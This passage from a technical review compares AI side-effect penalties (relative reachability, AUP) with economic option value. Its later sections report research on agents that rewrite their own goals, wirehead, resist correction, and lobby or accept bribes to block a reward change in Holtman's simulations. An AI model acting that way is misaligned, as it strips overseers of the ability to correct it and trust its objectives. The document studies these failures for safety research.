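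A single learned reward function replaced the random ones. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, then trained on the task with the penalty for another 3.9 million. The results below compare it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

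| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The penalty raised the computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per run. A cruder penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its initial state, did better on side effects in the tasks without random cells. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none in the task with random cells. Unlike the cruder penalty, AUP penalizes changes only lightly if the agent can quickly reverse them, such as moving a crate. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in k steps in either direction, the attainable value of any auxiliary reward function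 with values between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, this limit is 1, out of a possible 10.

In the main comparison, the agents worked in the environments they had trained in. In a separate test with a new environment in every episode, AUP could still reduce side effects without losing reward, but only with a richer encoding than a single number. Using four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than using one, unlike in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also warn that the auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent, in which case AUP would not penalize such damage.

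Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) returned to small grids in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, after other work had moved towards more realistic worlds. Their agent can smash vats to take a shortcut, and some vats have a person trapped inside. They compute the penalty from random rewards, as in AUP, and add a separate reward for helping others. In the simplest world without a trapped person, the penalty raised the share of intact vats from 4% to 99.5%. With a person in a vat on the shortest path, the unpenalised agent rescued the person 98.7% of the time just by taking the shortcut. The penalty alone reduced this to 0.3%, and adding the reward for helping raised it to 99.8%. Smashing a vat is irreversible in both worlds, and the penalty cannot distinguish doing so needlessly from doing so to rescue someone.

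For agents based on language models, which act through software tools, researchers have mostly graded individual actions instead of counting states, as Waghmare and Sufi do. *POLAR* (2026) derives a graded reversibility score from a structured description of how actions and objects are related. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for with some loss, and those it cannot compensate for at all. It argues that only better tools, not a better planner or language model, can make actions already taken easier to undo. Such classes take much less computation than RR or AUP, but they only describe how hard an action is to undo, not how many other possibilities the agent loses if nobody undoes it.

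### What counts as doing nothing

Both penalties need an action that represents doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. In a grid world, the agent stays where it is, but a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. A driving agent that compares its actions with this crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

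A designer can replace inaction with a safer default, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues accept this where experts already know a safe policy, but note that designing one takes time and is not always possible. Using a safer default also makes the method less appealing, because the designer then has to know something specific about each environment.

Rollouts raise a related difficulty because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent considering a jump will therefore predict a fall, even if it knows how to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting with the agent's actual policy instead. This lets the agent count on its own later precautions, which is reasonable only if it will take them.

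Inaction can also be a poor point of comparison in chaotic environments, where any movement eventually changes almost everything. If the agent's model is good enough to predict these changes, even walking across a room will appear to have an enormous impact. Describing states more coarsely helps, for example by ignoring the positions of air molecules. Lindner and colleagues also consider comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, so that disturbances the agent did not cause average out, but they knew of no penalty that did this at the time.

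### Setting the weight

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the agent does not do its task. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary function. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. In SafeLife, where the default weight was 0.1, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

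In the AXRP interview, Krakovna advises starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This worked in the box world, where a broad range of weights gave the desired behaviour. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it causes harm. Tuning in a simulation reduces the danger if the simulation resembles the place where the agent will work.

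For some tasks, no penalty weight works. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that produces a little mostly toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. A weight low enough to let the plant run also lets it release the toxic waste. The problem is the deviation measure, which needs information about which effects people mind. Krakovna likewise doubts that an impact measure can be useful without drawing on human preferences.

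Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They also replace AUP's Q-functions, which are hard to compute for a language model, with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. The penalty adds up how far each evaluator's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After each step, the weight changes by

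λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel one violation. If the default action is always harmless and the evaluators' scores always distinguish other actions from it, the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed α.

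They tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, an agent without a penalty had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target rate of 10%, the agent's rate was 10.9% and its reward was 49. Always choosing the least harmful action earned 35. The games have no action for doing nothing, so a language model counted the violations in each available action, and the action with the fewest became the default. AUP's original designers assumed that nobody could supply such judgments in advance.

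The evaluators' scores also don't have to measure lost options, so the method uses AUP's arithmetic without its connection to reversibility. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after somebody has observed harm, and if the harmful action was irreversible, the higher weight can protect only what is left.

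## The two penalties measured against option value

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measure what an agent could still achieve, while the economic formulas measure what someone would gain by still having a choice. In the economic examples, the decision-maker knows their goals but doesn't yet know what a forest or a planning module is worth. In the side-effects problem, the designer has given the agent a reward that may be wrong, and the right one becomes clear later. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because an unknown payoff from a state is equivalent to an unknown reward for being in it.

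### The charge for a lost ability

Let R be the right reward function. The agent has a probability for each candidate for R, and R̄ is the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. Somebody reveals R at date T. V_R(s) is the highest expected return from state s for an agent that knows R and pursues it. Suppose the agent is choosing between an action a and doing nothing, which would put it in state s_a or s_∅ at date T. The correct charge for the action is the expected fall in what the agent can achieve once it knows the goal, discounted to the present:

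charge(a) = γᵀ · E[V_R(s_∅) − V_R(s_a)].

The agent should act if the action raises its expected R̄ before date T by more than this charge.

In the planning module example, suppose that installing the new module means deleting the old one. An agent that waits for the test expects 1.5 in the second period, while an agent that installs at once expects 0.5, so the penalty for installing at once is 1. Installing at once gains only 0.5 in the first period, so waiting is better by 0.5, which matches the result from the rule for quasi-option value (QOV).

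The charge combines two kinds of loss, which the following derivation separates. An agent that will never learn R can do no better than pursue R̄, because the expected return of any fixed policy equals its return under the average reward. This agent corresponds to Traeger's decision-maker who can postpone the action but expects no news. The QOV of a state is therefore

QOV(s) = E[V_R(s)] − V_R̄(s).

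Traeger defines QOV for a single all-or-nothing action. This version applies the same subtraction to a state with any number of later choices. The result cannot be negative, for the same reason as before. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) uses the same argument for an agent choosing between repairing a failing plan and falling back on another.

Leaving out the discount factor and substituting gives

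charge(a) = [QOV(s_∅) − QOV(s_a)] + [V_R̄(s_∅) − V_R̄(s_a)].

The QOV terms measure what the agent loses by being unable to use news. The V_R̄ terms measure the loss to an agent that expects no news, and they include simple option value (SOV) because V_R̄(s_∅) counts the chance to act later. In the original module example, an agent without news expects 0.5 in the second period whether or not it has deleted the old module, so the whole penalty of 1 comes from lost learning. If the chance of a good module is only 30%, an agent without news would keep the old module and earn 0, while one that had deleted it would expect to lose 0.5. Adding this 0.5 to the learning part, which is now 0.9, gives a total penalty of 1.4.

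### When the right reward arrives after a delay

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a model that comes close to this charge. In it, a designer who knows R plays a game with an assistant that doesn't. The assistant learns nothing about R until a random date, when the designer announces it in full. The paper compares the assistant to an Uber driver with no customer yet, who should wait somewhere convenient for many likely routes.

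They prove that the assistant should maximise the average reward R̄ until the announcement, plus its expected ability to pursue R afterwards. If the designer has the same chance p of announcing R at every step, the assistant can instead maximise an ordinary reward,

R̄(sᵢ) − [p/(1 − p)] · E[V_R(sᵢ^∅) − V_R(sᵢ)],

with the discount factor reduced from γ to (1 − p)γ. Here sᵢ^∅ is the state after i steps of a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The formula has the form of a task reward minus a side-effect penalty, but its weight has a definite meaning. It is 1 if p is 50% and 0.11 if p is 10%, and it approaches zero as correction becomes unlikely. An assistant that nobody will ever correct should simply maximise R̄. For a designer who knows only the average time until correction, Turner and colleagues recommend setting p to 1 divided by that time.

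The assistant pays this penalty at every step until correction. If an action permanently lowers its expected ability by L, the payments add up to

L · pγ/[1 − (1 − p)γ],

which is L discounted to the uncertain date of correction. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10 costs 9.1 if the chance of correction is 10% per step, 5.0 if it is 1% and 0.9 if it is 0.1%. A penalty with a stepwise baseline charges a permanent loss only once, so its weight should be the whole factor multiplying L, which is never more than 1.

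The formula holds for any baseline policy. Because it counts both gains and losses, the baseline adds an amount the agent cannot influence, and leaving it out would not change the best policy. The choice between the starting state and the inaction baseline therefore matters only if the designer ignores gains or treats them as harm. The stepwise baseline is different because it depends on the agent's earlier actions.

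This result does not show that RR or AUP is optimal. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their game. They also assume that the assistant cannot affect when the designer announces R. They warn that, in practice, an agent that values its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it or move too far away to reach.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

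Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. They give the agent an extra reward,

β · D(s) · Σ F(i)·Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and β is a weight. Each task is to reach one particular state, every state is equally likely to be the target, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, because they treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any step. According to Turner and colleagues, this is approximately a special case of their theorem, with equal probability on every goal of reaching a single state.

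On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere with other people's affairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with its task reward removed, it could do better than by following the baseline policy. In their example, the world will move permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. Both states are reachable only while the world stays in the original state, so the agent has a reason to keep it there. With γ = 0.99, this reason disappears only if a future task is at least 100 times as likely to require the new state as the old one. An agent that takes the sushi off the belt has the same kind of reason.

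To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that followed the baseline policy, and reward the real agent for a future task only when both have reached the target. If nothing in the environment is random, this makes task i worth min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)}, where s′ is the baseline state. Since min{x, y} = y − max{y − x, 0},

Σ F(i)·min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)} = Σ F(i)·Vᵢ(s′) − d_RR(s; s′).

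The agent cannot influence the sum on the right, because the baseline runs from the start of the episode. The rest is RR, which is therefore the correct penalty for an agent whose true goal is equally likely to be any single state, except that it does not reward gains.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in the sushi, vase and box worlds and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, where the agent collects coins and may push boxes into positions where they get stuck. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state loses that reward once it collects one, whether or not it also gets boxes stuck. That agent got every box stuck. The future-task agent got none stuck in the two-box version when its values were calculated exactly, but exact calculation needed too much memory in the three-box version. There, a future-task agent that used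 a neural network to estimate the values got an average of 1.04 boxes stuck. In the sushi world, the agent using estimated values interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

They tried values of the weight β from 0.3 to 1,000 and, for the exact agents, kept the highest that still allowed full reward on the current task. β therefore depends on how cautious the agent can be without losing reward on that task. A task that is easy to do carefully gets a large β, even if nobody will want anything from the agent afterwards.

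### Exchanging one option for another

Suppose an agent has a module for translating into French and room for only one such module. Today only, it can replace this module with a German one, after which nobody can restore the French one. Tomorrow a customer will want a translation worth 10, into French or German with equal odds. Replacing the module closes one option and opens another of equal value. The next table shows how each rule counts the change, with losses as positive numbers:

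| Rule | French | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Losses only, as in RR | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Absolute changes, as in AUP | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both penalties remain positive in their original units. The choice can be modeled with five states: the start, two in which one of the modules is installed tomorrow, and two in which the agent has finished one of the jobs. Switching makes two of these states unreachable, so RR without discounting is 2/5 = 0.4. If the two jobs are the auxiliary functions, AUP's penalty is 20 and its scale is 10, a ratio of 2. Both measures discourage the switch, although the agent expects to earn 5 tomorrow whether or not it switches.

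The correct penalty also depends on how likely the customer is to want French. If the chance is 70%, the correct penalty for switching is 7 − 3 = 4. If it is 30%, the penalty is −4, and the agent should switch even if it loses 3 by doing so. The RR and AUP penalties stay the same in both cases unless the designer changes the weights.

With the same goals and weights, the three rules give the same figure for any action that makes no goal easier to achieve. Suppose the agent has both modules and deletes the French one. It loses 10 on the French job and nothing on the German one, so all three rules give the average loss, 5. The whole 5 is QOV, because an agent with both modules expects 10 if it will hear which language the customer wants and 5 if it has to guess.

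Ignoring gains can be reasonable. Krakovna and colleagues criticise empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, because it might stay the same if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, since new possibilities would offset the loss of old ones. With the right weights, the correct charge would avoid this mistake because the diner wants the sushi more than the vase, but a designer often doesn't know the weights. People tend to arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so existing possibilities are probably more valuable than random replacements. Ignoring gains is a rough way to build in that assumption.

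AUP penalises gains for a different purpose, to weaken the agent's reasons for avoiding shutdown. The correct charge has no term for this, because it is calculated on the assumption that correction will arrive whatever the agent does. If greater ability makes correction less likely, the designer needs a separate term for that effect.

### Six differences

| | Correct charge | RR | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
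| Which goals count | Every candidate for the right reward, weighted by its probability | Reaching each state, with equal weights | The designer's auxiliary functions, with equal weights |
| Gains in ability | Offset losses | Ignored | Penalised |
| When information arrives | Only losses that remain at that date count | No date; losses count at each step | No date; changes count at each step |
| Chance of correction | Changes the charge | No effect | No effect |
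| What sets the size | The rewards at stake, the chance of correction and the discount rate | A weight chosen by tuning | A weight chosen by tuning, after scaling |
| Whose abilities count | Those of whoever will act on R | The agent's | The agent's |

RR and AUP work out separately how well the agent could pursue each goal, as though it already knew which one to pursue. They therefore include the value of learning the goal even if the agent won't learn it in time. In the example with room for both modules, suppose the agent must prepare the translation before it hears which language the customer wants. It can prepare only one, so it expects 5 with or without the French module, and deleting that module loses no expected value. The RR and AUP penalties are still the same as when the agent learned the customer's choice in time.

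If the agent removes a module and restores it before anyone needs it, the correct penalty is zero, but relative reachability (RR) with an inaction baseline penalises the agent for as long as the module is missing.

AUP's scaling removes information about how much is at stake. If both translation jobs were worth 100 instead of 10, the charge for deleting one of two modules would rise from 5 to 50, but AUP's scaled penalty would stay the same. The designer would have to know the stakes and raise λ by hand.

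### Counting other agents' options

The people who will use a preserved option often have abilities and aims that differ from the agent's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own future abilities with the returns that others can expect. In their basic model, one agent finishes its task before the others act. On its last step, it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂ · Σ P(V)·V(s′),

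where r₁ is its own reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and each V is a possible value function for the others, with probability P(V). The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much their returns count. The value functions can describe what people will actually achieve, so the method does not require them to act perfectly.

In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time in a grid world with a factory and a single key, and each had to make a box. The first agent learned its behaviour with α₁ = 1, while the second followed a fixed policy:

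| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. A penalty based on the first agent's own abilities would give it no reason to return the key, because keeping the key makes the factory easier for that agent to use.

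Another argument against letting gains offset losses applies when several people are affected. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate it with a doll that several agents want to play with. An agent rewarded for the others' average return moves the doll closer to most of them. An agent that gets no credit for raising anyone's return above its starting level leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one agent worse off. The correct charge can trade off one person's possible goals against each other, since only one of them will turn out to be right. When the goals belong to different people, they may all be right, and averaging over them can make one person worse off to benefit another.

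The method needs a realistic set of value functions for other people, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain one. They also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent might avoid finishing its task to escape a negative final reward. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of AI agents, proposes measuring which interventions a supervisor could still make. This would count the principal's options directly, but the proposal does not yet include a formula for weighing them.

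### Does a penalty count option value twice?

An agent that already plans for later choices and new information needs no penalty for closing off options. In a textbook passage quoted in the OECD chapter, Freeman and colleagues describe calculating QOV as redundant in such a case. The same applies to an agent that solves the game of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, because the objective it maximizes contains E[V_R].

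Suppose the customer has a 70% chance of wanting French, and switching to the German module earns the agent an immediate 5. Keeping the French module is worth 7 and switching is worth 5 + 3 = 8, so a fully informed planner switches. If the designer also subtracts the correct charge of 4, switching appears to be worth only 8 − 4 = 4. The agent then keeps the French module and earns 1 less on average.

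A penalty can also count part of the loss twice. An agent that pursues R̄ over its whole future, without expecting new information, already counts the change in V_R̄, so it needs a penalty only for the lost QOV. In the module example with a 30% chance of success, that penalty is 0.9. The full penalty of 1.4 would count the expected loss of 0.5 twice.

The objection is therefore correct for an agent that knows its reward may be wrong, has sound probabilities for the alternatives, and plans past the time when the reward is corrected. Most agents in the side-effects experiments meet none of these conditions. They treat the reward they receive as certain, which makes R and R̄ the same, so they calculate a QOV of zero however far ahead they plan. Many also ignore anything that happens after the current task ends. A penalty therefore adds a consideration that these agents leave out.

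Li (2026) makes a broader claim in *Metis AI*, which argues that certain computer-based tasks should stay under human leadership. Li writes that standard expected-value optimisation systematically underweights QOV, and so commits too early, because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. This is true of an agent that considers only acting now or never. In the original module example, such an agent installs the new module immediately, while an agent that plans for the test waits, and both maximise expected value. Li presents the higher threshold for irreversible investments as contradicting expected-value optimisation, but that threshold results from maximising an investment's expected value over time. Reinforcement learning is not one-shot either, since its value functions include later choices. The underweighting Li describes comes from leaving possible news, or possible changes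 of goal, out of the model.

### Random goals in place of a prior

Planning ahead does not help if the agent's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the customer will want German, and switching modules costs 5. The agent expects switching to raise tomorrow's earnings by 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, for a net gain of 4. If the chance is actually 50%, switching does not raise tomorrow's expected earnings, so the agent loses 5 on average. A penalty such as AUP's, which does not use the agent's probabilities, can prevent this mistake if its weight is large enough.

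The same penalty would also stop the agent from switching when its belief is correct, forgoing a gain of 4. If w is the chance that the odds are really even, switching gains 4(1 − w) − 5w = 4 − 9w on average, so blocking the switch is worthwhile if w is above 4/9, or about 44%. This fits the argument in *Photons = Tokens* (2026) that flexibility becomes more valuable as the current model becomes more likely to be wrong. But the number of open options is a poor guide to the value of flexibility unless the right model would give some of them value.

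A designer with no prior may find it more practical to protect many random goals than to identify the right one. In the online discussion of *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a DeepMind safety blog post summarizing this research, someone suggested that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than ensuring that it learns that goal.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested how well preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals also preserves its ability to pursue an unknown one. They used the worlds in which an agent can push a crate into a corner or bump into a pacing person. An AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary functions acted for 10 steps. They scored it on its return so far plus the best it could still achieve under a reward function it had not seen, and compared it with an agent trained without a penalty.

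| Reward revealed at step 10 | AUP's advantage, crate | AUP's advantage, person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| The same functions, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

AUP did better on 78% of the random functions in the crate world but only 49% in the person world, and Turner and Tadepalli could not explain the difference. The last two rows show the kind of protection a hedge should give, with a large benefit if the designer's intentions were the usual ones and a small loss if they were the reverse. But the large benefit is unsurprising, because Turner and Tadepalli had helped to design AUP to reach the goal without the side effect in such worlds. The mixed results for random functions are better evidence about unknown goals.

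The experiment also provides little evidence about how to count gains, evidently because its two worlds are too simple. The researchers tested another agent by removing the absolute value from AUP's penalty. As printed, the new formula penalizes increases in the agent's average ability and rewards decreases, which is the opposite of what their theorem recommends. The agent still behaved exactly like the AUP agent.

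Random goals are a kind of prior. Giving every state an independent random reward treats all features in the state description alike, so what the penalty protects depends on how the designer describes the state. If the description records the position of every crate but only one fact about a person, most of the variation among the random goals will concern crates. Learning the weights from human feedback would bring RR closer to the correct penalty, but it would require some of the information the method was meant to avoid needing. The penalty gives no direct weight to an agent's code and goals unless the designer includes them in the state.

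## Changes to the agent's own code, goals and beliefs

Quasi-option value (QOV) assumes that whoever decides in the second period will choose by the same standards as whoever kept the option open. This is usually reasonable for decisions about a forest or a factory, but a change to an agent's own code, goals or beliefs can make the assumption false.

The planning module shows how much depends on this. The new module is worth +3 or −2 per period at even odds, and the old one is worth 0. Running the new module while keeping a copy of the old one is worth 2, but only if somebody restores the copy after a bad result. Let q be the probability that this happens. The agent expects 0.5 in the first period. In the second, a good module brings 3, and a bad one loses 2 unless somebody restores the copy, so the total is

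0.5 + ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 × (1 − q) = 1 + q.

Installing the new module and deleting the copy of the old one is worth 1. A trial, which keeps the copy, is worth 1 + q. If the new module never restores the old one, q is 0 and the copy is worthless. Waiting for an independent test is worth 1.5, so a trial is better than waiting only if q is above 0.5. For a less promising module, q must be higher. If the chance of +3 is only 30%, the trial is worth −1 + 1.4q, which is better than keeping the old module only if q is above 0.71.

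The new module may also restore the old one by mistake after a good result. If it does so with probability f, the trial is worth 1 + q − 1.5f. If it restores the old module equally often after good and bad results, then f = q, and keeping the copy reduces the value of the trial by 0.5q.

There are two reasons q might be low. The new module may plan too poorly to detect its own flaws, which better tests could fix. Or it may detect them but not switch back, because its goal has changed too. To judge how likely the second case is, a designer has to know when an agent would choose to change its goal.

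### Three ways to value a self-modification

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can change its policy or utility function at any step without penalty. Its choice depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let u be its current utility function, with values between 0 and 1, and π its current policy. Let u′ and π′ be the ones it selects for the next step, and h′ the history up to that step.

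| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γV^π′(h′)] | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present goal, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts what it will do under its new policy if it modifies itself.

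The first theorem is that a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. No future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9, and the new function gives every future this value. The chess-playing agent that replaces its goal through a bug in the text interface makes this change. It would do so even if it correctly predicted its later behaviour, because the new function gives that behaviour the maximum value too.

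The second theorem is that an ignorant agent is indifferent to which policy it installs. The installed policy has no effect on the future the agent predicts, so the agent assigns the same value to two actions that make the same move but install different policies. It may therefore install a policy that ruins its performance.

The third theorem is that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Suppose its present policy is optimal for its present goal, and it considers a new policy that would do worse after some observation. Every possible observation has a positive probability in the model, so installing the worse policy would lower the agent's expected value, and an optimal agent will not install it. The same argument applies at each later step, so every successor acts optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard (2012) proved an earlier version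 in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, while theirs covers every optimal policy.

A realistic agent thus satisfies the first QOV assumption without the designer having to penalize self-modification. The agent remains free to make useful changes, such as installing a faster program that behaves the same way. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it does not rule out the chess player altering the chess program to report wins.

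Many learning agents are not realistic in this sense. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the result. The agent must use a model to evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a self-modification will affect its later policy, and its goal must not endorse self-modification. Model-free agents, which learn values without predicting what will happen, don't meet the first condition. Q-learning doesn't meet the second, because it calculates values as if the agent will always choose the best action later. Krakovna and colleagues tested their side-effect penalties on Q-learning agents, so the theorem doesn't apply to those agents.

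The realistic agent also has a serious drawback. If the designer specified the wrong goal, a corrected successor would do worse by that goal, so the agent resists the correction for the same reason it rejects a harmful change. Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. If an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, the agent has a reason to make itself stop learning. An agent that explores may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. In all these cases, the agent protects its own later choices by destroying someone's chance to use new information.

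### Errors that grow

Everitt's theorem is about perfect optimisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents that fall slightly short. An ε-optimiser picks actions whose expected value is at most ε below the best available. If it cannot modify itself, this limit applies at every step. If it can, the value it loses from step t onwards may be as large as

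min{ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)}.

The possible loss grows with time because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ that starts at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step, so the agent can install a successor that will lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and still be within ε of the best by its own estimate. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss reaches 10 by step 45, which is all the value the agent could have achieved.

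Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most it can lose is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The agent will not install a successor that it considers worse, so the original error does not grow.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it, so their result can't be used to predict how fast a real agent would deteriorate. But it shows a weakness in any charge for self-modification that uses the agent's discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins 44 steps from now adds less than 0.1 to the charge. A designer who cares about the distant future should calculate the charge with a discount factor closer to 1.

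It is also unclear how far these theorems apply to language models. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls it an open question whether such systems will preserve their goals when they repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement. It recommends rechecking earlier guarantees after each revision that affects how the system selects its successors.

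### Why the penalties miss a change of goal

Two side-effect penalties, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP), do not detect a change of goal that leaves the agent's abilities intact, so they do not protect against a hedonistic or ignorant agent making such a change. Krakovna and colleagues calculate reachability, and Turner and colleagues calculate auxiliary values, by assuming that all later choices will be the best ones for reaching the given state or earning the given auxiliary reward, whatever code will make those choices.

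After the chess player replaces its goal, the interface still accepts the same moves, so the agent could reach every board position as easily as if it had spent the turn doing nothing. The RR and AUP penalties are therefore both zero, even though the agent will never again try to win. A change of code can also go unpenalized. If an agent deletes its planning module without replacing it, the calculation still includes the best possible plans, even though no remaining code could produce them. A change to the agent affects the penalties only if it alters which actions are available or what those actions do, as when the agent deletes a tool it needs for a task.

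Adding the agent's code and goal to the description of the state does not solve the problem on its own. States in which the chess player has its old goal would then count, but the agent could return to them by sending one more command. Without discounting, RR would still be zero, because the calculation assumes that the agent would send that command whenever reaching the target state required it. If the old goal were gone for good, RR would register a loss, but with equal weights on all states, the loss would be the same whether the new goal was harmless or disastrous.

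### Predicting what the successor will do

A penalty can detect changes to the agent's goal only if the state includes the agent's code and goal, and the value of a state depends on what the agent in that state will actually do. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives equations of this kind for a realistic agent. Each state consists of a reward function, r, and the rest of the world, x. To evaluate a state by a fixed reward function R, Holtman predicts the action that an agent with reward function r would take there, scores the result by R, and repeats this for each later state. The formula maximizes over policies only when predicting that agent's decisions.

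A designer can change the option-value charge in the same way. The earlier version used V_R(s), which assumes that the agent will pursue the right reward, R, as well as possible. Let W_R(s) instead be the return by R if the code in state s makes the later choices, including the choice of how to respond when somebody announces R. If the announcement comes at date T, the charge for action a is

charge(a) = γᵀ · E[W_R(s_∅) − W_R(s_a)],

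where s_∅ is the state that would result from doing nothing. For the planning module, there is no discounting. An agent that waits for the test expects 1.5 in the second period. One that installs the new module and keeps a copy expects 0.5 + q, so the charge is 1 − q. Installing gains 0.5 in the first period, which exceeds the charge only if q is above 0.5, as before. A calculation that assumed perfect later choices would set q to 1 and charge nothing.

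The main difficulty with this repair is that somebody has to predict the successor's behaviour. RR and AUP require a model of the environment, but W also requires a model of the new code, including how it will respond to correction. Holtman's agent has perfect foresight in a small simulated world, but a real agent may be unable to simulate a successor more capable than itself. The *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* survey mentions theoretical work on how an agent could justify trusting such a successor. In practice, the designer would probably have to estimate W by testing, so the accuracy of the charge would depend on the quality of the tests.

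The choice of R also matters, because an agent that evaluates every change by its present reward function will count a correction as damage. In Holtman's main example, an agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people will press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent can divert a tenth of its output to lobbying, and in Holtman's simulations it lobbies to delay the button. Holtman prevents this with a correction term that gives the agent, when the button is pressed, the difference between what it would have earned under the old rewards and what it will earn under the new ones. The agent then has no reason to hasten or delay the change, and in the simulations it stops lobbying.

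But the agent might still remove the correction term if somebody offered it enough in return. Holtman simulated an outsider who offered the agent free petrol cars for removing the term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. Holtman then added a fixed penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent did not accept until the offer reached 5,006 cars.

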